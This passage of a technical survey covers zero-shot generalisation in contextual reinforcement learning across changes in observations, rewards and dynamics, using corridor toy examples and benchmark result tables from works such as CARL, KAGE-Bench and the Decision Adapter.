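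Their method uses a simulator that can show the same state from two camera angles. It trains a network to represent both pictures the same way, but to represent states differently if they differ in their rewards or in where actions lead. In one experiment, they trained a simulated walker with camera angles of up to about 34 degrees to either side and tested it at 45 degrees. The method did better than two others that did not make this comparison between angles. The agents received the camera angle as input, so the context was observed.

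Information is lost if, for example, the agent can read the sign only from cell 1, because the two possible states in cell 2 then look the same. The best plan is to step left, read the sign and then go to the end with the reward. This takes two moves if the reward is at the left end and four if it is at the right, for an average return of (0.9 + 0.729)/2 ≈ 0.81. The plan requires memory, because when the agent returns to cell 2 it sees what it saw at the start. A memoryless policy with one fixed action per observation has an average return of at most 0.45.

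Even the best policy therefore has a gap of about 0.09 between this corridor and one where the sign is always readable. Adding a memory to the network may not be enough to get the gap this small, since an agent that could always read the sign in training had no reason to learn to go and look for it.

A test can change the meaning of a signal by swapping the colours, so that green stands for left. An agent that learned the training code then walks to the wrong end every time and gets a return of 0. No policy can follow both codes, because the agent behaves the same way under either code when the sign is green, and the one end it can reach is rewarded under only one code. Its returns under the two codes add up to at most 0.9, an average of 0.45, which it could also get by ignoring the sign and always going right.

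Memory does not help, because the episode ends before the agent gets any evidence about the code. If the episode continued after a visit to the wrong end, the agent could turn round and earn 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. As it stands, the test violates the principle of unchanged optimality, the requirement that one policy be optimal in every training and test context. A low score would not show that the agent has poor vision. The test would be fair if it displayed a key to the colours and training included both codes, so that the agent could learn to use the key.

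### Why tests with one training context are mostly visual

Kirk and colleagues surveyed 55 environments, ten of which vary only the observations. They note that benchmarks with one training context and many test contexts mostly use visual changes because generalising from one context is so difficult. The motive for testing such changes is usually practical, since engineers may want to train a robot in one simulator and use it in places that look different.

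An agent trained in only one context gets no evidence about what might vary. If the dynamics or rewards change in the test, the best actions may change too, and nothing in training indicates how. Irrelevant visual changes do not affect the best actions, and researchers can often guess what such changes will look like. They can then use data augmentation to train the agent on similar changes, for example by cropping, recolouring or overlaying the images. Kirk and colleagues point out that useful augmentations are easiest to produce for visual variation.

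### The Distracting Control Suite and its successors

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds visual distractions to six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems such as swinging up a pole or making a two-legged figure walk. The distractions move the camera, recolour objects and replace the background with images from up to 60 videos, but leave the physics unchanged. The strength of each distraction ranges from 0 to 1. At a camera strength of 0.2, for example, each camera angle can change by up to 18 degrees.

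In the static version, a distraction stays fixed throughout an episode, like a context. In the dynamic version, the camera drifts and the video plays, so the current camera position and video frame are part of the underlying state.

When Stone and colleagues trained agents without distractions, the best methods lost half their score at a colour strength of 0.6 or a camera strength of 0.2. Blending less than 10% of a new image into the background had the same effect. Training with distractions helped agents handle camera changes and especially background changes, but hardly helped at all with colour changes. With more training videos, agents did worse on those videos and better on unseen ones, up to a point.

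Combining all three distractions was harder still. The table shows average scores for QT-Opt, a standard algorithm, trained with randomly cropped images. The distractions were present during training, so the scores also reflect how hard it is to learn with them.

| Setting | Static distractions | Dynamic distractions |
|---|---|---|
| No distractions | 820 | 820 |
| Easy | 317 | 343 |
| Medium | 165 | 103 |

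In the medium dynamic setting, the methods barely outperformed a "blind" agent whose camera pointed away from the task. The distractions also lowered scores more in combination than their separate effects would suggest. In the easy static setting, the agent kept 88% of its undistracted score with the camera distraction alone, 92% with colour alone and 60% with background alone. Multiplying these gives about 49%, but the agent kept only 39% with all three together.

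The DMControl Generalization Benchmark uses clean images for training and has three test settings: "color hard", "video easy" and "video hard". *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) reports these scores for "video hard". DrQ (2020), SVEA (2021) and SMG are earlier methods, and ACO-MoE is the paper's own.

| Task | DrQ | SVEA | SMG | ACO-MoE |
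|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 168 | 510 | 764 | 845 |
| Finger spin | 54 | 353 | 910 | 490 |
| Walker stand | 278 | 814 | 955 | 971 |
| Walker walk | 110 | 348 | 814 | 920 |

Scores are now much higher on some tasks, but the newest method is far behind SMG on finger spin. Claims to be the best also depend on which methods are compared. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) reports a 33% improvement over the next-best method on cartpole swing-up in the same setting, but the two papers share only four comparison methods.

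Many earlier studies tested only changes of background colour and video. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods with seven types of distraction after training in clean environments. It focused on model-based agents, which turn each image into an internal representation and use it to predict several steps ahead. An unfamiliar image can distort the representation, and the error then grows with each predicted step.

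The VIGOR method gives half of each training batch a slight image shift and the other half a slight shift plus a strong alteration. It trains the agent to predict the same future from the strongly altered images as from the slightly shifted ones. On six DeepMind Control tasks, its average score was 777.6, compared with 752.0 for the next-best method and 599.1 for the agent VIGOR builds on. An agent trained with the whole batch strongly altered reached 48% of VIGOR's performance.

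On four simulated robot-arm tasks, VIGOR averaged 131.8, compared with 91.8 for the next-best method. The middle half of VIGOR's scores averaged only 58.7, so a minority of high scores accounts for much of its overall average.

### Changing one visual factor at a time

The KAGE-Bench study by Cherepanov and colleagues shows which visual changes harm agents' performance most. Its environment is a simple platform game with 34 pairs of training and test settings. The two settings in each pair differ in one visual parameter but have identical dynamics and rewards. The researchers trained PPO agents ten times on each pair, giving them only the current image as input. The table gives average success rates for each type of change.

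| What changes | Training | Test | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% |
| Lighting effects | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% |
| Colour of the level layout (one pair) | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% |
| Distracting objects | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% |
| Appearance of the agent's character | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% |

These figures use the best result each run achieved at any point in training, chosen separately for the training and test settings. The final agents may have done worse.

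Results varied widely around the averages. Agents trained on a black background lost 92.2% of their success rate on a purple one. Those trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 18.8% on three new colours, and those trained on three background pictures lost nothing on a fourth. Seven distracting shapes identical to the agent's character caused a 92.0% drop. This may be partly because agents lacked information, since a single image may not show which shape the agent controls, whereas a memory of how the shapes moved could.

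Both return and success rate can mislead. With image filters, agents rarely finished the level but still travelled 88% as far as in training. Because moving forward earns reward, the return can understate such a failure. Conversely, a policy that just keeps jumping to the right succeeds 59% of the time, but its return is far below that of the trained agents because jumping carries a penalty.

Cherepanov and colleagues also tried several established remedies on the hardest pairs. Covering parts of the training images with coloured patches helped on seven of eight pairs, but large gaps remained. Agents trained with methods that crop or shift the images, including DrQ and SVEA, did not learn the game at all. According to the researchers, these methods disturb the on-screen positions that the agent needs to judge its distance from cliffs and obstacles.

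## Contexts that change the reward function

When the context changes only the reward function R(s,a,c), the agent starts in the same places, its actions have the same effects and each state looks the same as before. Different outcomes earn reward, so the best action in a given state may change. In cell 2 of the corridor, the agent should go right if the reward is in cell 4 and left if it is in cell 0. The agent therefore needs to be told the goal or to have evidence from which to infer it.

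A new reward function can leave the best action unchanged. If cell 4 paid 2 instead of 1, going right would still be best, but the return would rise from 0.9 to 1.8. An agent trained with the smaller reward and tested with the larger one would have a generalisation gap of −0.9, even though it behaved the same way in both. Kirk and colleagues warn that the size of the gap may mean little when training and test rewards are not comparable. Success rates avoid this problem, as do returns measured against the best known return for each goal.

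### Ways to tell the agent its goal

A goal-conditioned policy π(a|s,g) takes the state and a goal description g as inputs. A single policy can be optimal in both corridors if g is "cell 4" or "cell 0". Agents may get information about the reward in several ways, or not at all.

- Goal coordinates give a target position as numbers. Similar numbers mean nearby places, which helps an agent reach positions it never had as targets in training.
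- A language instruction can also name the kind of task. *CSO* (2026) trains one policy on 45 simulated robot-arm tasks, with instructions such as "close the drawer".
- Rewards during the episode let an agent with a memory infer the goal from the results of its own actions.
- With no signal, the agent can only choose actions that work well on average.

Tests in the same benchmark can differ in whether the agent sees the goal coordinates. One example is Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. According to *METTA* (2026), the coordinates are usually hidden in the ML1 test, where all episodes come from one type of task, but shown in ML10 and ML45, which mix many types. An ML1 agent therefore has to discover where the target is, while an ML10 agent is given the location but may still have to work out what to do there.

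A task number, like a random seed, identifies the goal without describing it, so an agent trained on tasks 1 to 45 cannot tell what task 46 requires. An instruction such as "open the drawer" is more useful to an agent that has learned "close the drawer" and "open the door", because it combines familiar words. If the agent fails, however, evaluators have to determine whether it misunderstood the instruction or could not carry it out.

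### The principle of unchanged optimality

In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) proposed that one policy should be optimal in every training and test environment, a rule that the swapped sign colours broke. They point out that researchers take the equivalent for granted in supervised learning. For example, a picture has one correct label, so some function labels every picture correctly, and the difficulty is finding it. In reinforcement learning, such a policy may not exist, because two environments can require different actions in the same state.

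Kirk and colleagues' practical rule is to give the policy all the information it needs to predict the best action, most simply by adding the context to its input. Whether a benchmark satisfies this rule therefore depends on the policy's inputs and memory as well as on the environments. Kirk and colleagues also note that designers of a benchmark with varying rewards must decide how to specify the goal, and that MDP Playground, one of the environments they surveyed, has no method for describing a changed reward function to the agent.

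In Biedenkapp's toy case, the action and context are binary, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise (r = a XOR c). An agent that sees the context can always get a reward of 1. Suppose instead that a fair coin decides the context, the agent cannot see it, and there is only one decision. A policy that chooses action 1 with probability p gets an average reward of p when c = 0 and 1 − p when c = 1, so its overall average is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ for every p. Memory cannot help, because there is no earlier step to remember.

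With more decisions, the agent's information matters more. The table gives the best expected total, without discounting, when the context stays fixed.

| What the agent receives | One decision | Ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The context | 1 | 10 |
| The reward after each decision, with a memory | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 5 |

The agent that sees its rewards loses half a point on average, because it has to guess once. Strictly speaking, this still violates the principle, since no policy without the context can guarantee all ten points in both cases. But the loss doesn't grow with the length of the episode, so it hardly matters in a long one.

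The best possible score also depends on how often each context occurs. If c = 0 in 80% of episodes, a policy that always chooses action 1 earns an average of 0.8 per decision without using any information about the current episode. The score is higher because the context is more predictable, not because the policy responds to it better.

A corridor with a hidden reward that is equally likely to be at either end works like a single XOR decision. As with the swapped sign colours, the agent gets no evidence about where the reward is before the episode ends, so its best expected return is 0.45, compared with 0.9 for an agent that knows the location.

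Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, make the general point by distinguishing two standards. The stricter standard is that a policy is close to the best policy for each environment, and the weaker is that it is close to the best single policy on average. Using environments with opposite best actions, they proved that every policy can fall short of the stricter standard by a fixed amount without practice in the test environment. In the XOR case, every policy meets the weaker standard and misses the stricter one by half a point.

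Adding training environments does not solve this problem. Irpan and Song expect an agent trained in few environments to settle on actions that suit some of them and ignore the rest. As the number of environments grows, the agent moves towards a compromise that may suit none of them well.

### When a test may break the principle

Suppose an agent's average return in the corridor with the hidden end is 0.40, which is 0.5 below the 0.9 available to an informed agent. Missing information accounts for 0.45 of this gap, and the agent's own mistakes account for the other 0.05. A larger network or longer training could recover only the 0.05. A test that breaks the principle mostly measures the effect of the information the designer withheld, unless its results are compared with the best return available to an agent with the same information.

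Such a test is still legitimate if the agent will lack the same information in use. A delivery robot might have to choose an entrance before anyone can tell it where the customer is waiting. A good policy then hedges, and the test should measure how well it hedges. Irpan and Song accept that the policy that is best on average may be enough in practice when the aim is robustness. Ye and colleagues give an algorithm that comes close to the best average return after training on a limited sample of environments. The test should give each context the same probability it has in real use, because the best hedge depends on those probabilities.

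By contrast, a self-driving car normally knows its passenger's destination, so hiding it in a test would reveal a weakness that rarely matters on the road. A test can also give the agent too much information. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, mention direct user feedback and electricity prices as rewards that an agent may discover only by acting. If a test supplied those rewards in advance, the agent would not have to discover them, which is the hardest part of the task.

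### Can an agent learn the shared policy efficiently?

The principle requires only that a shared optimal policy exists. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) asked whether an algorithm can find such a policy without an impractical amount of experience. In their model, each episode has H steps, returns lie between 0 and 1, and all environments share the same states, actions and starting state.

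The problem is easy if the reward functions are almost identical. If two environments have the same dynamics and their rewards differ by at most ξ for every state and action, then the return of any policy over H steps differs by at most ξH. When ξ is much smaller than 1/H, a good policy for one environment is also good for the other.

Malik and colleagues proved that the problem can become extremely hard once the differences are around 1/H. Their result holds even under these favourable conditions:

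- All the environments have the same deterministic dynamics.
- One policy is optimal from the starting state in every environment.
- A known algorithm can solve any single environment efficiently.
- The learner can query the outcome of any action in any state without having to travel there.

In the worst case, finding a policy whose average return is within ¼ of the best linear policy's, with probability at least ½, still takes exponentially many queries. The number grows with the smaller of |A|^H and 2^d, where |A| is the number of actions and d is the number of features that describe a state and action.

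The proof uses a branching tree of actions. With two actions and 30 steps, the tree has about a billion routes, and small differences in reward are enough to make it hard to find the one route that works everywhere. Solving a single environment may not help, because the route found may be good only there.

The task becomes manageable if one policy is close to optimal from every state in every environment, and not only from the start. For environments with the same deterministic dynamics, Malik and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the policy one step at a time:

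1. Sample many environments and follow the actions chosen so far, which lead to the same state in all of them.
2. Try each possible action and record its reward.
3. Estimate the best return still available from the next state in each environment, and add it to the reward.
4. Average the totals over the environments and choose the action with the highest average.

The number of queries grows only polynomially, and the reward functions can differ by any amount as long as the shared policy exists.

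The XOR case shows why the policy has to be good from every state. Suppose one action leads to a safe reward of 1 in every environment, and another leads to an XOR decision. The best return after the second action is also 1 in each environment, so the algorithm's averages for the two actions are equal. But if both contexts are equally likely, a single policy can get only 0.5 on average from the XOR decision. This problem could not arise if one policy were optimal from every state.

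These proofs concern worst cases, so they do not imply that a typical benchmark takes exponentially long. Malik and colleagues also call the setting of their positive result a toy one, because real environments are rarely deterministic. The results do show that a designer cannot assume a problem is learnable just because it satisfies the principle.

### New goals from known families

A new goal may put new values into a familiar template, such as another target position, or it may require a kind of behaviour that training never rewarded. Among these studies, the largest test of the first kind of goal is XLand, a simulated 3D world that Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*.

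An XLand goal combines simple relations, such as holding, seeing or being near something, or being on it, using "and", "or" and "not". One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one. The reward is 1 at every step where the goal is satisfied and 0 otherwise. The agent receives its goal and a first-person view but not the reward. It can still recognise success because the goal defines it. Stooke and colleagues observed agents experimenting with objects until they reached a rewarding state.

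The main test set had 11,746 tasks held out from training, made from 1,678 combinations of world and game, each played with seven different co-players. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of these tasks. It failed on tasks that humans could not solve either, such as making an opponent pick up an object, and on one task that a physics bug made impossible.

An agent needs only one successful step out of 900 to earn some reward, so Stooke and colleagues also compared each score with an estimate of the best score that a fixed set of earlier agents could achieve. The agent's median score was 112% of this estimate, and its 10th-percentile score was 82%. Scores can exceed 100% because the estimate is based on those earlier agents rather than on an optimal policy.

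The agent played 42 further tasks designed by hand, many unlike anything common in training. They included Capture the Flag, which it had never played in training. Its average return across the 42 tasks was 585, which is at least 65% of the optimum because no agent can earn more than 900.

This is strong evidence that an agent can follow new combinations of familiar relations. It does not isolate the effect of changing the reward function, because the worlds and co-players also changed. It also does not show how the agent would handle a relation outside the fixed set, such as "balance the sphere on the cube".

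### New kinds of goal

Meta-World tests agents on new positions of objects and goals and on new types of task. *Meta-World+* (2025), a revised version of the benchmark, distinguishes between these two kinds of change. Agents train on ten types of task in ML10 and 45 in ML45, and in each they are tested on five other types.

*Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) tested MAML, which trains initial network weights so that an agent can learn a new task in a few updates. These updates use experience from the test task, so the test does not measure zero-shot generalisation. Even so, the final success rate was only 21.0% on the training tasks and 13.2% on the test tasks.

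| Test task | Success | Similar training task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 42% | Open a door | 80% |
| Sweep an object into a target | 20% | Sweep | 25% |
| Open a drawer | 4% | Close a drawer | 55% |
| Place an object on a shelf | 0% | – | – |
| Pull a lever | 0% | – | – |

The paper attributes successful transfer to similar mechanics, and the door tasks fit this explanation. The drawer tasks also share an object, yet almost nothing transferred. The arm must pull a drawer to open it but can push it closed, so a shared object may not be enough for transfer. The low training scores also make the test hard to interpret, since an agent cannot transfer skills it has not learned. New Meta-World tasks often change the objects and how they move as well as the reward function, so a failure may not be due to the reward function.

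### Policies that accept a new reward

Another approach trains a policy without rewards and specifies the reward function afterwards. Researchers call these policies behaviour foundation models.

1. Learn a vector of features, φ(s), for each state.
2. Train a policy π(a|s,z) to maximise the artificial reward φ(s)·z for many different vectors z.
3. At test time, collect some states labelled with the new reward.
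4. Find the z for which φ(s)·z best matches those rewards, usually by minimising the squared error.
5. Run the policy with this z, without further training.

In the corridor, φ could have one feature per cell. A reward in cell 0 then gives z = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the policy goes left. If the labelled states include neither end, every observed reward is 0 and the agent learns nothing about where to go. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) notes that z can instead come directly from a goal state, so the same policy can also be goal-conditioned.

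*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites experiments on the DeepMind Control Suite in which such policies performed about 80% as well on new tasks as leading methods trained on each task. The features limit which rewards a policy can handle. If they record position but not speed, no z can represent a reward for moving fast. Even a good overall match to the reward can mislead the policy. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that minimising the error over all states may leave the highest rewards inaccurate, and these matter most for choosing actions.

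The literature calls this "zero-shot reinforcement learning", but Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that the method is by design unsuited to zero-shot generalisation in the usual sense, because it needs reward data from the new task. If the designer knows the reward function and labels the states in advance, the labels describe the goal. If the agent has to collect the labels over several episodes, it gets practice that a zero-shot test does not allow. Bagot and colleagues propose collecting them efficiently by trying values of z expected to give either high reward or useful information, but have tested this only in a 9 by 9 gridworld.

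Grigsby and colleagues compared behaviour foundation models with meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many rewarded tasks so that it can adapt to new ones. One comparison used a 9 by 9 grid in which every cell has its own reward and the agent looks for the best cell. When the layout was fixed and only the reward function changed, over six test episodes the behaviour foundation models adapted to new rewards without having trained on any rewards, while the meta-learning agent needed many training reward functions to generalise. When the layout also varied, the behaviour foundation models failed.

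The paper's method, MetaBFM, combines the two approaches. In one experiment, the agent trained on 10,000 simulated walkers with different bodies and joints, and the only task reward was for walking. On new bodies, the ordinary meta-learning agent failed to follow new rewards for walking backwards, crouching and walking while crouched. MetaBFM improved on all three by estimating z from the rewards it received, and it kept improving well beyond the two episodes per body it had in training.

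On ML45, MetaBFM matched the ordinary meta-learning agent on the 45 training tasks but failed on the five new ones. Grigsby and colleagues then added a different reward, for reaching a hidden target, to all 50 environments. They chose targets from states that agents had visited while exploring, so the task required only familiar behaviour. MetaBFM's success rate rose over repeated episodes when it estimated z, but stayed near chance when it relied on what it had learned from the training rewards. MetaBFM therefore adapted to a new reward function much more easily when the agent could already make the necessary movements than when it had to learn a new manipulation skill.

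## Contexts that change the dynamics

When the context changes only the dynamics P(s'|s,a,c), the starting states, the observation of each state and the reward function stay the same, but actions have different effects. A robot arm that applies its usual force to a heavier box lifts it more slowly, and a walking robot that pushes off normally on ice may fall.

The best action does not always change with the dynamics. Suppose every step in the corridor has a 20% chance of slipping, which leaves the agent where it was. Going right is still best in every cell, but the expected return from cell 2 drops from 0.9 to about 0.86, so even a perfect policy has a generalisation gap of about 0.04. If the controls are instead reversed, so that pressing right moves the agent left, the best action in every cell becomes pressing left.

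*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* calls contexts overlapping if a single policy that ignores the context can do well in all of them. Contexts are non-overlapping if every memoryless policy that ignores the context falls well short of the best return in at least one context. For example, normal and slippery corridors overlap, but normal and reversed controls do not.

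### Robust, informed and adaptive policies

An agent can cope with varying dynamics in three ways.

- A robust policy behaves the same way in every context. A robot might take short, slow steps on every floor, slippery or not.
- An informed policy receives the context as an input, such as a measured friction coefficient, so the robot can walk faster where the grip is good.
- An adaptive policy has a memory and infers the context from the effects of its actions. The robot notices its feet sliding and shortens its steps.

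Researchers often train robust policies with domain randomisation, drawing the training contexts at random without telling the agent which one it is in. The agent learns what works well on average. Researchers can also train for the worst context, but Biedenkapp points out that this makes the agent very cautious and lowers its average return. An informed policy can avoid compromising between contexts, but someone has to measure the context and choose which features to include. An adaptive policy doesn't need these measurements, but it needs evidence about the context and enough time to use it.

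### The corridor with reversed controls

Suppose the corridor's controls are normal in half the episodes and reversed in the other half. The agent can see which cell it is in but not whether the controls are reversed.

| Policy | Normal controls | Reversed controls | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses right | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Presses at random | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Learns the context from its first move | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.8145 |
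| Knows the context from the start | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

No policy without memory averages more than 0.45. Pressing at random has a lower average than always pressing right but a better worst case, so the choice between them depends on whether "robust" refers to average or worst-case performance.

The agent with a memory starts by pressing right. If it lands in cell 3, the controls are normal, and it presses right again for a return of 0.9. If it lands in cell 1, the controls are reversed, and it presses left three times to reach cell 4. The reversed case takes four moves in total, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. The agent's average return is (0.9 + 0.729)/2 = 0.8145.

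Adapting is worth 0.3645, the difference between 0.8145 and 0.45. The agent loses 0.0855, the difference between 0.9 and 0.8145, because it has to find out the context by acting. Better training cannot remove that loss, because the first move is always a guess. If an adaptive agent averaged 0.70 in a test, it would be 0.2 below the informed agent, but only 0.1145 of that gap would be due to its own mistakes. As in the XOR case, hiding the context breaks the principle of unchanged optimality.

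Memory did not help when the hidden context was the location of the reward, because the agent got no evidence before the episode ended. Here the hidden context changes the dynamics, and the first move reveals it. An agent that can see the results of its actions often gets evidence about the dynamics at every step, even when it earns no reward.

The evidence must also arrive before a mistake becomes permanent. If the agent started in cell 1, a wrong first press would take it to cell 0 and end the episode. Memory would be useless, and the best average return would be 0.405, compared with 0.81 for an informed agent. Similarly, a robot that can only discover ice by falling over needs to know about the ice in advance.

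### Hidden and observed contexts in CARL

Benjamins and colleagues built the CARL library from familiar environments, such as pendulums and simulated walkers, by turning physical constants like gravity, friction and mass into adjustable context features. Experimenters choose each feature's range for training and testing, and whether the agent observes it. About 91% of the features are continuous, so experimenters can change them gradually to see where performance starts to fall.

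Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent on a pendulum with its default settings and then multiplied one feature at a time by factors from 0.1 to 2.2. Changing the range of starting angles or speeds had almost no effect. Changing gravity, the pendulum's length, its maximum speed or the simulation's time step often lowered the return. The task was hard below 0.7 times the default maximum speed and suddenly became easier above it, whereas the return fell more smoothly as the pendulum was made longer or shorter. Some of these losses may have been unavoidable, since even an optimal agent can earn less when the physics changes.

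The researchers then trained agents on varying contexts, with and without the context added to the observation. The agents that observed the context did not always perform better.

| Environment | What varied | Which agent did better |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | Viscosity, from 1 to 2.5 times the default | Informed |
| Pendulum | Length, from 1 to 2.2 times the default | No clear difference on average |
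| CartPole | Pole length and the time between control updates | Informed, when updates were far apart |
| CartPole | Pole length and gravity | Uninformed |

On Walker, the informed agents learned faster, reached a higher return and failed less often in the test. Only the version that received the viscosity alone avoided a large drop in the test; adding all the constant features removed this advantage. On the pendulum, the informed and uninformed agents had similar averages, but the informed agent did better at some unseen lengths and the uninformed agent did far better at others.

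Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the effects of gravity and pole length partly cancel out in CartPole, which would make the context unnecessary. They found that context information helped in most CARL environments but concluded that appending it to the observation may not be the best way to provide it.

### Letting the context change the network

Appending the context to the state treats a robot's mass like one more joint angle, although mass affects what all the other measurements mean for the choice of action. Beukman and colleagues designed the Decision Adapter to use the context differently. It works as follows:

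1. The state enters the main policy network as usual.
2. A second network, called a hypernetwork, receives the context and produces the weights of a small extra module, the adapter.
3. The adapter sits between two layers of the main network. It transforms the features passing through and adds the result to them.
4. The rest of the main network turns these features into an action.

All contexts share the same hypernetwork, so what it learns in one can help in another. The rest of the training procedure does not change.

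The main comparison used a task very similar to the corridor with reversed controls. The agent must keep a number x close to zero, and x changes at a rate of c × a, where a is the action and c is the context. When c changes sign, the same action pushes x the other way. Beukman and colleagues trained on c = −5, −1, 1 and 5, and tested on 201 values from −10 to 10, with 16 runs per method. An agent that ignored the context did badly. Appending the context worked reasonably well, but the Decision Adapter did best, including outside the training range. It also did best in a version with two coefficients, where appending came second.

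The appending method did as well as the Decision Adapter on CartPole when only the pole length varied. Both reached nearly the maximum return, and earlier work had found that agents without any context information could also generalise well in this environment. The Decision Adapter did better only when Beukman and colleagues expanded the context with irrelevant numbers that were always 1 in training and 0 in the test. The appending method's return dropped sharply as they added more of these numbers, and it was lower with 20 of them than the Decision Adapter's was with 100.

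They found a similar pattern with a four-legged robot called Ant, which they trained with masses of 5 (the default), 35 and 75, then tested on 200 masses from 0.5 to 100. However, changing irrelevant inputs from 1 to 0 alters what the agent observes, not the dynamics, much like changing irrelevant backgrounds in visual tests. These results therefore mainly show that the adapter is less easily misled by useless inputs. The clearest evidence that it handles the dynamics better comes from the task with the changing sign.

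The Decision Adapter needs the true context as input. When the context was inaccurate and noisy, its performance fell to about the level of the appending method. The adapter also took longer to train and could overfit if the training contexts were too similar.

### Training in one context when the physics is known

Training in several contexts can be expensive if each one requires a different robot. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* replaces some of this experience with calculation. Its method, context sample enhancement, assumes the designer knows how the next state and the reward change with a small change in the context. It takes a real step from the training context c₀ and estimates where the same action would have led in a nearby context c:

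estimated next state = observed next state + (rate of change with c) × (c − c₀).

It adjusts the reward in a similar way and trains the agent on the altered step, with c as an input.

For example, suppose a cart's next speed is v + a − cv, where v is its current speed, a is the push it receives and c is the friction. With v = 2, a = 1 and c = 0.1, the next speed is 2.8. The next speed changes with c at a rate of −v = −2, so the estimate for c = 0.2 is 2.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 2.6. This estimate is exact because the formula is linear in c. When the formula is not linear, the paper proves under certain smoothness conditions that the error in the estimated values grows at most with the square of the distance from c₀.

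On a pendulum task with varying gravity and target torque, context sample enhancement and local domain randomisation both consistently beat ordinary single-context training. Local domain randomisation collects real data from nearby contexts. Context sample enhancement had no real data from other contexts, but it sometimes performed much better than local domain randomisation, for instance at target torques above 0.6.

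The two more complex robot tasks in the paper varied the target speed or direction, so they tested changes in the reward function rather than the dynamics. Ordinary training did best in the running task at target speeds above 2.6. The method also requires deterministic dynamics, an observed context and known rates of change. A context that can only be "normal" or "reversed" has no rate of change, so the method would not work for the corridor's controls in that form.

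### Inferring the context in a world model

When nobody can measure the context, the agent has to infer it. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, added a context encoder to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. The encoder turns a short record of recent observations and actions into a few numbers, and is trained to make those numbers useful for predicting the next observation. The world model takes these numbers as an input, and the agent never receives the true gravity or string length.

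Röder and colleagues trained an agent on two CARL tasks, swinging a ball on a string into a cup and making a two-legged figure walk. They also tested it on context values outside the training ranges.

| Task | Context feature | Training range | Test values outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-cup and walker | Gravity | 4.9 to 14.7 | 0.98 to 4.9, and 14.7 to 19.6 |
| Ball-in-cup | String length | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.03 to 0.15, and 0.45 to 0.6 |
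| Walker | Motor strength | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.1 to 0.5, and 1.5 to 2.0 |

Inside the training ranges, all the methods scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on a normalised scale, so it made little difference whether the agent knew or inferred the context. The next table shows scores for values outside the ranges, averaged over the middle half of the results. The informed and inferring agents each had two versions, and the table shows the better one. The figures for domain randomisation are calculated from the reported percentage improvements.

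| Task and input | Domain randomisation | Informed | Inferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-cup, measurements | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Ball-in-cup, images | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Walker, measurements | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Walker, images | – | 0.78 | 0.76 |

On ball-in-cup, an agent that inferred the context scored nearly twice as high as one trained with domain randomisation, but both scores were still low. On the walker with measurements as input, the agent trained with domain randomisation did as well as one that was told the context and came close to the one that inferred it.

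Röder and colleagues think the informed agents may have overfitted to the context values from training, as the informed racing agent may also have done. But when one feature was inside its training range and the other outside, an informed agent had the highest score in three of the four comparisons.

When Röder and colleagues altered one of the encoder's numbers, the world model predicted both a shorter string and a faster swing, so the encoder may not have learned gravity and string length separately. The agent may not need to know each value, because a simple pendulum's swing rate depends on the ratio of gravity to length. A context inference method can therefore help with control without recovering the quantities the experimenter changed.

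### Contexts that require opposite actions

One policy can often do well across many contexts when gravity or mass changes gradually between them. Reversed controls are harder because a compromise between two good policies can be useless. If one context requires a force of +1 and the other a force of −1, averaging them gives zero force.

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks* introduced the Actuator Inversion Benchmark to test such cases. Some of its environments reverse the controls or swap two of them, and most of these also vary a physical property such as mass or arm length. Others vary only physical properties such as gravity and motor strength. The training, interpolation and extrapolation sets each contain 20 sampled contexts.

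The paper's method infers the context from recent steps and passes it to a hypernetwork. The hypernetwork produces one set of adapter weights, which three networks share: one predicts the next state, one chooses actions, and one estimates their value. Only the prediction errors train the hypernetwork, so it has to represent how actions affect the environment. The design suits reversed controls because the context can multiply the networks' internal features, including by a negative number, instead of only being added to the inputs.

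The table gives normalised scores over all three sets of contexts, averaged over the middle half of the results from ten training runs.

| Method | Type of policy | Overlapping contexts | Non-overlapping contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Robust | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Context appended to the state | Informed | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Decision Adapter | Informed | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Amago, a recurrent network | Adaptive | 0.73 | 0.73 |
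| Shared hypernetwork | Adaptive | 0.76 | 0.80 |

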